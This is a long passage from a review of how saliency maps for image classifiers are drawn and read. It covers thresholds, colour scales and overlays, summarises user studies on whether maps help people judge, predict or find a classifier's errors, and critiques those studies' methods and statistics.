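When the two cut-offs are equal, the rule becomes a threshold, and the map has only two levels. At a threshold of 0.5, a pixel with a value of 0.51 looks as important as one with 1, and a pixel with 0.49 looks as unimportant as one with 0, so the threshold creates a sharp edge between nearly equal values. Other thresholds fix the area, for example by showing the top 5% of pixels, so the map highlights some pixels even if the classifier found almost no evidence anywhere.

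Smoothing makes the evidence look more spread out. Suppose one pixel has an attribution of 9 and its eight neighbours have 0. If software replaces all nine values with their average, each pixel gets 1. The total is still 9, but it now covers nine pixels instead of one.

Whoever draws the map must also decide how to show negative attributions. Grad-CAM discards them. Other maps show absolute values, so a region that counted against "husky" is highlighted just like one that counted for it. Rashid and colleagues used absolute values for two of the rival methods they tested because those maps scored better than the signed ones. Keeping the signs but scaling brightness from the map's smallest value to its largest can mislead even more. If the attributions run from −0.9 to 0.1, a region with an attribution of zero gets a brightness of 0.9 out of 1, and the viewer sees strong evidence where there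 was none. A scale centred on zero avoids this by leaving zero uncoloured and giving positive and negative values different colours of equal strength.

For facial attributes such as eyeglasses, Rashid and colleagues drew evidence for the attribute in red and evidence against it in blue. In the common blue-to-red heatmap, however, blue marks regions that hardly affected the classifier's decision. A viewer who has learned one scheme will misread the other unless a legend explains it.

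Even a well-designed signed scale can hide evidence that cancels out. *MorphoSHAP* computes Shapley values for shapes found in the image, some of which lie inside others. A pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. If a large shape contributes +0.4 and a small one inside it contributes −0.4, the small shape's pixels add up to zero and look irrelevant. The method's bar chart would show both numbers because it lists each shape's contribution separately.

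### Over, beside or instead of the photograph

An overlay mixes the colour of the map with the photograph in a proportion α:

displayed value = α × map + (1 − α) × photograph.

When the map is overlaid at an opacity of α = 0.5, a photograph pixel of brightness 0.2 becomes 0.6 where the map value is 1, and a pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes 0.9. The same attribution therefore looks different on a dark coat and on snow. Raising α makes the map easier to read but hides the photograph in the places the viewer has most reason to inspect.

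Placing the map beside the photograph leaves the photograph intact, but the viewer has to match positions by eye. A slider that gradually uncovers the map is a compromise. An outline keeps the inside of the region visible but drops all differences in attribution within it. A box does the same and usually includes corners where attribution was low. The most drastic form shows only the top regions, which makes them clear but hides the rest of the photograph, such as a second animal or a caption at the edge.

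### One map, nine drawings

Zhao and colleagues tested whether such choices change how people judge a map. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 on photographs of everyday objects whose exact outlines were known. Ninety people took part, 49 recruited online and 41 college students. A third saw the maps as masks with a single threshold, a third as five contour lines, and a third as heatmaps.

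In each of 60 trials, a participant saw a photograph with the object outlined and a grid of nine drawings of the same map. The drawings differed only in their cut-offs. The participant selected every drawing that captured the object, meaning that the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts. The main measure was the number of drawings selected, from zero to nine.

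Zhao and colleagues chose maps that only partly matched the object, because the drawing style would not change how people judged a map that fit perfectly or missed entirely. In a third of the trials the maps were too large. The bright area covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of the bright area lay on the object. In another third the proportions were reversed and the maps were too small. In the rest, both proportions were in between.

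People accepted more maps that were too large (3.59 of the nine drawings on average) than maps that were too small (2.41). They accepted more of the oversized maps when these were drawn as contours (4.24) or heatmaps (3.90) than when they were drawn as masks (2.63).

The type of drawing had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how much a closer fit between the map and the object increased acceptance. Fit was measured as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the area covered by either. For each 0.1 increase in fit, people accepted about 0.85 more contour drawings, 0.80 more heatmaps and 0.44 more masks. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, although people rated contours as more mentally demanding.

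Zhao and colleagues conclude that viewers use the gradations in a heatmap to discount its dimmer regions, which they can't do with a mask. This is plausible, but one of their own results doesn't fit it well. Viewers responded in much the same way to heatmaps with the full range of colours as to heatmaps whose two cut-offs were close together around 0.5, which are nearly masks. The mask thresholds were also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some masks must have shown almost the whole picture and others almost nothing. These extreme settings may explain part of the masks' disadvantage.

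People also more readily accepted maps with a compact bright area on a dark background than maps with many scattered intermediate values. Zhao and colleagues measured this variation with entropy, which is higher for more varied maps. With each additional unit of entropy, the odds that someone accepted a drawing fell by a factor of about eight for masks and six for contours. Unexpectedly, people accepted drawings slightly more often when the object had a complicated outline than when it had a simple one.

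The choice of cut-off could determine whether people accepted a map. All nine drawings in a grid came from the same attributions, yet people typically accepted some and rejected the others. When a map was too large, they preferred higher cut-offs, which shrink the visible area. In an early version of the experiment, which showed one drawing at a time, answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order in which the drawings appeared. People outside the laboratory usually see just one drawing, so their judgements may be less stable than those in the main experiment.

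What people judged here was the fit between a map and an object, which is a matter of plausibility and not of faithfulness.

### Detail and colour on X-rays

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, measured the diagnoses of eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists who looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of vertebrae with the help of a convolutional classifier and Grad-CAM maps. The clinicians could drag a slider to move between the X-ray and the map.

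The study compared coarse maps, taken as is customary from the network's last convolutional stage, with fine maps taken from the stage before it. The choice of stage changes the attributions as well as their appearance. The study also compared two colour schemes. Half the clinicians saw the traditional blue-to-red scale, which shows only importance. The other half saw a "semantic" scheme suggested by a physician in earlier work, with red for a predicted fracture, blue for a predicted absence of fracture, and stronger colour for more important areas.

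| Difference in accuracy, percentage points | All clinicians | Under 5 years' experience | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine maps over coarse maps | +4.1 | +1.3 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Traditional colours over semantic colours | +4.9 | +9.7 | +4.1 (not significant) |

Fine maps helped most when the classifier answered "fracture", with an advantage of 13.4 points. When it answered "no fracture", coarse maps did better by 5.9 points, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In one rare type of fracture, the fine map highlighted a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the coarse map highlighted a bony projection at the back that this fracture doesn't involve. An experienced surgeon could presumably make better use of such a precise hint than a beginner.

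The advantage of fine maps could come from the X-rays they accompanied, because every clinician saw fine maps for the same nine X-rays and coarse maps for the other nine. Famiglini and colleagues found that clinicians rated the two sets as about equally complex, but with nine X-rays in each, this is only mildly reassuring.

A worse problem with the colour comparison is that clinicians with traditional colours read the classifier's answer as text, whereas those with semantic colours had to infer it from the colour of the map. The semantic-colour group may have been less accurate only because a written answer is clearer than a colour code. That would also explain why the gap was larger among less experienced clinicians, who probably relied more on the classifier.

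The statistics also deserve caution. The analysis expanded the scores of 16 people into samples of 100, which makes the differences look more certain than 16 people's scores can justify. The 95% interval for the overall advantage of fine maps is 4.5 to 5.9 points, which excludes the observed advantage of 4.1. The overall colour difference is also inconsistent with its parts. It was 8.3 points on fine maps and 5.6 on coarse ones, so with nine X-rays of each kind the average should be about 7, not 4.9.

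However, a later study by one of the same researchers, *Spot the Relevance* (Cabitza, 2026), found that coarser maps scored significantly higher on relevance. It compared maps of radiological images from the same two stages of a network, with the coarser maps coming from the last stage. Both results can be right, because a map may seem less relevant overall and still contain the one detail that settles a diagnosis. Neither study alone is enough evidence for choosing a level of detail for a clinic.

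The other experiment on drawing in Müller's review, reported by Yang and colleagues in 2021, found no difference in how well people predicted a classifier's answers with heatmaps and with a display that used blur. Müller concludes that the influence of drawing on performance is probably small. The null result fits the similarity between heatmaps and contours in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, since in both cases the alternatives conveyed much the same graded information in a different style. Neither experiment tested a drawing that drops the negative evidence or rescales a weak map to look strong, so the null result gives no reason to expect that viewers would cope equally well with one.

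### Tidier maps, and what people like about them

New methods often promise maps that people will find clearer, and three studies from 2026 tested that promise in different ways.

*MorphoSHAP* had 43 people do two tasks. In the first, they saw a heatmap next to the image with everything hidden except the map's top region, and chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method, so none had the advantage of showing more. People named the object correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with *MorphoSHAP*, 85.6% with ShapBPT (Rashid and colleagues' method), and 81.6% with a SHAP variant based on rectangles.

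In the second task, people picked the best heatmap for a labelled photograph. They chose *MorphoSHAP* 60.1% of the time, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%, so Grad-CAM was far less popular even though people had recognised its regions most often. Participants were instructed to avoid highlights "so broad that they became uninformative", which may have counted against Grad-CAM's soft blobs. *MorphoSHAP* also had the shortest median decision time in the recognition task, 6.78 seconds, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

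The recognition task improves on asking for opinions because it has an objective right answer. But that answer concerns the object rather than the classifier's decision. People can easily name a cut-out of a dog's head whether or not the classifier used the head.

Rashid and colleagues asked twenty people to rank four maps for each of four photographs by how much the maps helped them understand the classifier's answer. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangle-based SHAP in 6%. The researchers did not test whether people understood the classifier any better with the maps they ranked first.

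*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* kept the drawing method the same and compared three versions of the classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to mislead it, and the third added a filter inside the network that blurs its intermediate feature maps. The 65 graduate students saw plain gradient maps from all three versions for 20 small images, half of clothing and half of animals and vehicles. They rated trust and sufficiency, meaning whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, then chose the most comprehensible map.

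| Training | Accuracy (clothing / animals and vehicles) | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% / 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% / 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% / 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students trusted the most accurate version least, though they saw only the maps and had no way to learn the accuracies. The retrained versions do hold up much better against images altered to deceive them, but their comments suggest the students were responding to how the maps looked. They called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed kind because it "better matches the object". If an ordinary classifier does depend on scattered pixels, a noisy map of it is accurate, and viewers ought to know about the noise.

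When viewers prefer a map, it is mostly because it agrees with what they already see in the photograph. Trimming a blurry map to the outline of the dog would make it popular but add no information about the classifier. If some of the original brightness lay on the snow, trimming would remove the most useful part. A map is informative to the extent that it would look different if the classifier worked differently. To find out whether viewers can notice that difference, an experimenter has to show them maps of the same photographs from classifiers that rely on different things, and check what they conclude about each classifier.

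## What can a viewer validly infer from a map, and what do viewers infer instead?

If the map of a husky photograph is faithful and the dog's head is bright on it, the viewer can conclude that the head influenced the "husky" score, in whatever sense of influence the method measures. This conclusion applies only to that photograph, score and method, but viewers routinely infer more.

### Where, but not what

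As Müller puts it, a map can show where the network is attending but not what it is doing with the information. A dog's head has a shape, a colour and a texture, and the map gives all of them a single brightness. Suppose a classifier's maps for "husky" and "shih-tzu" both highlight the head of the same dog. The maps would look the same whether the "husky" score depended on pointed ears and the "shih-tzu" score on long hair around the muzzle, or both scores depended on the black nose that the two breeds share.

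*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes this problem in bird photographs, where heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. In a starker example from *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), three gradient-based methods highlighted the nose for both a "big nose" classifier and a "pointy nose" classifier. But the classifiers' outputs were inversely related, so they can't have been using the nose in the same way.

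Some image properties have no location. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a map can't highlight contrast or lighting, even if they determine the classification, because they belong to the whole image. Missing evidence has no location either. When the network in their study failed to detect an object, such as a horse, the map usually highlighted very little. A viewer could see that the network had detected little evidence of the object, but not what evidence it would have needed.

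A map also doesn't show how regions work together. The beak and the wing had the same Shapley values whether the classifier needed both or only one of them. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied this with artificial data built from logical rules such as AND and OR, because nobody knows the correct reasoning for a photograph. They included irrelevant inputs, which a good method should never rank above a relevant one. Every method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least one scenario. Scores for pairs of inputs distinguished the logical relations better, but an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, too many to draw on one photograph. Failure rates on artificial data are little guide to failure rates on photographs, but maps of photographs lose information for the same reason, which is that one number per input cannot record a relation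 between inputs.

The map also doesn't show whether the answer is right. Alqaraawi and colleagues give an example from an object-detection network. In a photograph of a train, the map highlighted the lines beneath it, perhaps because the network had learned to detect trains by their rails. In a photograph with no train, the network still labelled the image "train", and the map highlighted edges that looked like rails. Both maps could be faithful, so the viewer has to check the photograph for a train to find the mistake.

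In the same example, a viewer learns little from one map about how the network would classify other photographs. The network might miss a train standing in long grass, or recognise that train by its windows. Viewers can try to work out the network's general rules from a series of maps, and experiments have tested how well they do.

### Why "husky", and rather than what?

A head that is highlighted for both breeds may be good evidence for "husky" but useless for choosing between "husky" and "shih-tzu". Elisha and colleagues classify such differences along two dimensions. The first, reference frame, is whether an explanation gives the evidence for a class ("pointwise") or the evidence for that class over an alternative ("contrastive"). The second, granularity, is whether the explanation concerns a single class or a wider group.

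| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why "husky"? | Why "dog"? |
| Contrastive | Why "husky" and not "shih-tzu"? | Why "dog" and not "cat"? |

Some questions are mixed, such as why the classifier answered "husky" and not some other dog. Popular methods such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients usually address the question in the top left cell.

Occlusion makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that covering each region lowers the two class scores by these amounts:

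| Region covered | Fall in "husky" score | Fall in "shih-tzu" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Tail | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Background | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The head is the brightest region in both pointwise maps. In the contrastive map (last column), the brightest region is the tail, because covering it reduces the husky's lead the most. Someone who looked only at the "husky" map would probably say the classifier told the breeds apart by the head.

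Whether software maps the class score or the probability matters here too. If there are only two classes, A and B, with scores S_A and S_B, the probability of A is

1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)),

which depends only on the difference between the scores. A map of the probability is then contrastive even if nobody intended it to be. With a thousand classes, it mixes contrasts with all the others, and the strongest rivals count most. A caption that says only "evidence for husky" leaves the viewer to guess which comparison the map makes.

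Standard deletion tests measure the probability of only one class, so they can't establish whether a map highlights what separates two classes. Elisha and colleagues propose a contrastive version for maps that are supposed to show why the classifier preferred class B to class A. Software blacks out the 10% of pixels that are brightest on the map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, each time recording the probability of A minus the probability of B. If the map highlights the deciding evidence, this difference should increase as that evidence is removed.

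### Comparing the map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes how viewers fill in what a map leaves out. In this theory, people start by assuming that the classifier will answer as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would draw to justify each possible answer. The closer the match for an answer, the more they believe that the classifier gave it.

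The theory is an application of Bayes' rule. Let x be the image, e the map and c a possible answer. The viewer's belief that the classifier answered c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the answers under consideration. P(c | x) is the belief before seeing the map. The other factor, p(e | c, x), is how likely the viewer would be to offer this map as a justification for c. It shrinks exponentially as the map departs from the viewer's own drawing d for that answer:

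p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ (1 − similarity)],

similarity = Σ_i e_i d_i / (√Σ_i e_i² × √Σ_i d_i²).

The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern of brightness and 0 if they do not overlap. The parameter λ sets how steeply belief falls as the match gets worse, and it is the only parameter that has to be fitted to data.

For example, an image shows a husky lying on a sofa. Before seeing the map, a viewer thinks it 80% likely that the classifier answered "husky" and 20% likely "sofa". The map highlights mostly cushions, so its similarity to the viewer's drawings is 0.3 for "husky" and 0.8 for "sofa". With λ = 4, the map multiplies the odds of "sofa" over "husky" by e^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, and the viewer's belief in "sofa" rises from 20% to 65%.

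If "shih-tzu" replaces "sofa" and the viewer would circle the head for either breed, the two similarities are equal and the factors cancel. The formula then predicts that a map of the head will not change the viewer's belief.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 30 that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. Each photograph came with two possible answers, the true label and an alternative. For the misclassified photographs, the alternative was the network's wrong answer. For the others, it was a class the network often confused with the true one.

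In the drawing experiment, 65 people marked the regions for the true labels and 72 others marked those for the alternatives. The averages of these drawings were used as estimates of the maps that viewers would have drawn. In the classification experiment, people guessed which of the two answers the network had given, 41 without seeing a map and 46 with one. The guesses made without maps were used as the starting beliefs.

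In 73% of trials, people without maps guessed that the network had answered correctly, but it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. Maps raised the rate of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about which answers were wrong. Across the photographs, the predicted and actual rates of correct guesses had a rank correlation of 0.86. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it, and the theory predicted many of these declines.

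The correlation somewhat overstates how well the theory works, because the starting beliefs came from real people looking at the same photographs and would have predicted a good deal on their own. The comparison with a version that used only those beliefs is more informative, and there the full theory predicted photographs left out of the fitting significantly better. It also outperformed a version that compared maps by adding up pixel differences and one in which belief did not fall steadily as the match got worse.

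The drawings are the weakest part of the evidence. For the true labels, the researchers asked people to enclose the object, but for the alternatives they asked them to enclose the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to. They also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels because their drawings differed too much from the average, so real viewers' expectations probably vary more than the theory allows. The 73% could mean that people expect a classifier to see as they do, or only that they expect it to be accurate, since both expectations lead to the same guess on photographs that people find easy.

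### Three common mistakes

Participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues also started with high expectations. All 64 had a technical background, and they predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. They expected it to be correct 67.3% of the time, but it was correct for only 42.9% of the photographs. The 67.3% figure pools people who had studied maps with people who had not, so it does not show that maps caused the overconfidence. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many photographs on which the network failed.

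Maps changed what people thought the network was using. Participants were asked to name features it was sensitive to. Features with a definite location, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, made up 83.9% of those named by people who had seen maps, compared with 54.6% for people without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Some of this is real learning, since the maps highlighted such parts. But a viewer who has learned to think in parts may overlook poor lighting as the reason for an error.

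A second mistake is to take a sensible location as proof that the answer is right. Müller reports that viewers tended to do this in a 2021 experiment by Ray and co-workers. The projection theory suggests that they do so because a highlighted face matches what they would have drawn themselves. But the face would match just as well when the answer is wrong, if the wrong class also has a face. Colin and colleagues also tested maps on two similar fox species that a network often confused. The maps did not help people learn which species the network would choose, and Müller suspects that this was because the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong answers.

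Viewers also tend to treat the features highlighted in correct answers as relevant to the classifier and those highlighted in wrong answers as irrelevant. Müller cites this finding from a 2022 study in which Balayn and co-workers interviewed AI developers about their use of maps. This reasoning fails in the railway example. If the network detects trains by their rails, rails explain its mistakes as well as its successes. A developer who dismisses the rail-like edges in the photograph without a train, because the answer was wrong, misses the best clue to the error.

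### Regions that people choose

Viewers may judge a map against the regions they would choose themselves, and those regions depend on how they are asked. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked the eyes of 62 people while they named the objects in 160 photographs and again while they explained their answers in writing. People looked more widely across the pictures when explaining than when naming. Evidence maps of a ResNet-50 resembled people's gaze during explaining more than during naming, and were closest to the gaze of those who explored the picture most.

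RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the class probability. Its maps matched human gaze better than Grad-CAM's did. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because RISE picks out what distinguishes a class from other classes, as people do when they explain. However, a plain silhouette of the object, used as a control, matched the gaze of the most exploratory explainers better than Grad-CAM and about as well as ordinary RISE. Only a version of RISE corrected for uneven masking beat the silhouette. Much of the resemblance between maps and human gaze may therefore arise only because both fall on the object.

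For some classes, people have no shared region in mind. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, had 33 people mark the relevant regions in paintings and then rank seven maps of CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, by how well they matched those regions. In the projection theory, viewers make a comparison close to this one in their heads. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the ranking was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake in a painting of Adam and Eve, but it was low for "lustful". In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often mistakenly marked other women as the Virgin Mary, so a map that picked out only Mary would have matched their markings poorly. Schneider warns that a map can be easy to read without making the model's reasoning clearer.

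Testing whether a region is useful requires someone to classify the image from that region alone, because resemblance doesn't establish usefulness. Müller, Thoß and colleagues had both people and a network do this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but 5% of each. They chose the visible part in four ways, using the gaze of 25 people, regions the same people had drawn, and two kinds of map of a ResNet-152. The maps were Grad-CAM and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over segments of the image.

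In the second of their experiments, 24 new participants saw a label and then a visible part, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network saw the same parts and had to place the true class among its five best guesses out of 365. For lighthouses and windmills, the results were:

| How the visible 5% was chosen | People correct | Network correct |
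|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96.0% | 35% |
| Drawing | 95.8% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 50% |

The two tasks differ in difficulty, so only the rankings within each column can be compared. People did equally well with gaze and drawn regions. The network did far better with drawn regions than with gaze regions, and also better than with regions from its own maps. Each percentage comes from only 20 photographs (80% is 16 successes and 50% is 10), so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

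The regions selected by gaze and by drawing had largely the same content. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the shape of the gaze regions, which were often scattered blobs, whereas people could ignore the gaps. As in deletion tests, the network's scores may also have been lower because a mostly black picture is unusual.

Which map helped people more depended on the type of scene. In offices and dining rooms, people made errors on 16.2% of trials with XRAI and 6.0% with Grad-CAM, but for lighthouses and windmills they made fewer errors with XRAI. In the indoor scenes, XRAI tended to pick out table legs, windows and dark computer screens, which are hard to recognise on their own, while Grad-CAM often showed the dishes on a dining table. The network recognised none of the indoor scenes from 5% of the picture. When a quarter or more was visible, it did best with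 XRAI, even though XRAI's small regions had helped people least.

Earlier experiments summarised by Müller and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether people or maps better pick out the parts of an image needed to classify it, depending on what people focused on. In 2019, Zhang and co-workers had people rank 50 segments of a scene by importance. Other people needed more segments to name the scene when they saw them in this order than in the order set by a network's map, because the human rankings put the main object first and left out its surroundings. In 2021, Rong and co-workers recorded the gaze of people telling apart two similar bird species. A network could classify the birds from a smaller area when it was chosen by gaze rather than by a map, because people had looked at the features that set the species apart.

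In 2023, Liu and co-workers found that maps made from human gaze scored higher on faithfulness to a network than maps that four methods computed from the network itself. The people whose gaze they used knew nothing about the network. Their maps could score well because people and the network relied on some of the same parts of the image, but the maps would stay the same if someone retrained the network to rely on the background.

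## Do maps help people predict a classifier or find its faults?

If people learn how a classifier works from maps, studying some should make them better at predicting its answers and finding its faults. Experimenters can test this by comparing people's predictions with the classifier's actual answers, and by planting a fault and checking whether people find it.

In prediction experiments, a map shown with the image people are asked about can give away the classifier's answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an extreme case, a map that highlights the upper half of a photograph whenever the classifier detects a bird and the lower half whenever it doesn't. People could predict every answer from such maps without learning anything about the classifier. If they see maps only for earlier examples, they have to work out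 a rule and apply it to a new photograph.

### Predicting answers to new photographs

Alqaraawi and colleagues used this harder version. Their convolutional network, a VGG16, detected 20 kinds of object in photographs, and 64 participants predicted its outputs for 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's outputs, which were six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw maps of these 12, made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

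People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. Maps did not make people more confident, and showing the network's numerical scores had no significant effect.

People had the most trouble with the network's errors. Across all groups, they were right on 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. People who saw maps did better on the errors, at 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, but still no better than chance.

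Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online, and found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. About 240 people passed the checks in each of three tasks. Each person saw one kind of map or none, and the maps appeared only with the examples. In the husky task, an InceptionV1 network identified the animal by its background. For the second task, the researchers chose leaves from two plant families because laypeople could not tell them apart by shape and would have to notice finer features such as veins or the leaf's edge. The third task used a ResNet-50 and two species that it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. In the husky and fox tasks, the network had misclassified half of the pictures, so people who simply named the animal would do badly.

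The table gives the share of the network's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over seeing no map.

| Map shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Computed without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
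| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM improved people's predictions by 21 percentage points in the husky task, a far larger effect than Alqaraawi and colleagues found. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks. The plain gradient did little for huskies but was among the best methods for leaves, perhaps because a coarse highlight is enough to show a snowy background, while veins need finer detail. No method helped in the fox task.

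### When both answers highlight the same place

People can learn a rule for predicting a classifier from its maps only if the highlighted content differs between its answers. Suppose the highlighted region contains snow in 90% of "wolf" answers and 5% of "husky" answers. A viewer who has learned this and sees snow in a new photograph should multiply the odds that the classifier will answer "wolf" by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Now suppose a classifier distinguishes two species of fox, and the highlighted region contains the fox's face in 90% of the answers for either species. Seeing a face in a new photograph then leaves the odds unchanged, because 0.90 / 0.90 = 1. To do better, the viewer would have to know what about the face mattered, which a map doesn't show.

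Colin and colleagues tested this explanation with software that approximates human judgements of similarity. They used it to compare the regions highlighted for the two classes in each task. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions looked very alike with every method. The fox maps were no less faithful and no more complicated than the others, so low faithfulness and complexity explain the results less well.

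Still, with only three tasks, other differences between them could explain the correlation. The husky network followed one simple rule, but nobody knows whether the ResNet-50 has any rule for foxes that a person could learn from 15 examples. The leaves also make the correlation harder to interpret, because they look alike too. Laypeople had no idea where to look on a leaf, so the location alone was useful to them, whereas anyone comparing two foxes would probably look at the face without being told. A better test would use the same two species throughout and compare a network that relies on different body parts for each species with one that relies on the face for both.

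### Do automated scores pick out the useful maps?

Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores don't predict which maps help people, but some other automated score might. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automated scores with human performance. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who each saw maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. In each of 12 trials, participants looked at three photographs of one class with their maps, estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on that class, and judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

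| Maps | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM significantly outperformed both other methods on the first task, but only LIME on the second. The differences are small, and because every group saw maps, the study can't show whether any of the maps helped. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so asking people about them would not have revealed that Grad-CAM worked best.

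Guided Backpropagation did best on the automated scores, coming first on four of the seven. Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each group, people estimated accuracy better for the classes whose maps scored well. They found 12 significant associations, but in seven of them people estimated accuracy less well for those classes. The most consistent scores were deletion and the share of the map's brightness inside a box around the object, which each agreed with human performance in two of the three groups.

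The count of seven contrary results may be slightly too high. Low values on two of the scores were supposed to mean a compact map, yet the two scores ranked the three methods in exactly opposite orders. One of them is called sparseness, and if a higher value means a sparser map, as the name suggests, two of the seven results are what we would expect. Each association also rests on only 12 classes, so anything else that made a class easy to judge could have produced it. These caveats don't make the scores good substitutes for testing people.

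### Noticing an error and explaining it

According to the projection theory, people predict a classifier's errors badly because they expect it to label images as they would. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps can correct this expectation. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people find easy to label but classifiers mislabel with high confidence. The study mixed these with ordinary photographs in 89 trials, which Yang and colleagues later reused to test the projection theory. The 160 participants guessed which of two labels the ResNet-50 had given each photograph. A quarter of them saw a map of the photograph, a quarter saw example images, a quarter saw both and a quarter saw neither.

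The coefficients of the study's statistical model convert to these rates of correct guesses for a typical participant:

| Photograph | No explanation | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classified correctly | 97% | 95% |
| Ordinary, misclassified | 27% | 44% |
| Natural adversarial, misclassified | 26% | 49% |

Maps helped with both kinds of error, and more with the adversarial images. Folke and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier tends to use strange features in such images, which the map shows. People with maps still guessed wrong on about half of the errors.

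The slight loss on correct answers matters more than it seems, because two-thirds of the photographs in the experiment were errors and most classifiers in use do much better than that. Let e be the share of images a classifier gets wrong. If the rates for ordinary photographs carried over, a map would add 16.3 points on the errors and cost 2.6 points on the rest, so it would improve people's overall accuracy only if

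0.163 × e > 0.026 × (1 − e),

which means that e must exceed about 14%. For a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, maps would lower the share of correct predictions from 93.8% to 92.1%. That may be a good bargain if a missed error costs much more than a needless doubt.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that maps made people worse at predicting a classifier's errors. They told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from a list that also included four random ImageNet classes. One group also saw five maps of the photograph, produced by three methods including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In the first experiment, which used 200 photographs, people picked the classifier's label 73% of the time with maps and 81% without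 them. Some workers had taken part in both groups, so a second experiment used separate groups and showed both the same 200 new photographs. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

The two studies set people different tasks. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, people chose between the true label and the classifier's wrong answer, so they only had to realise that the classifier had made an error. A map that misses the object is a good hint that it had. Shen and Huang's workers already knew about the error and had to work out what the classifier had mistaken the object for. Maps seem to help people notice an error more than they help people explain it.

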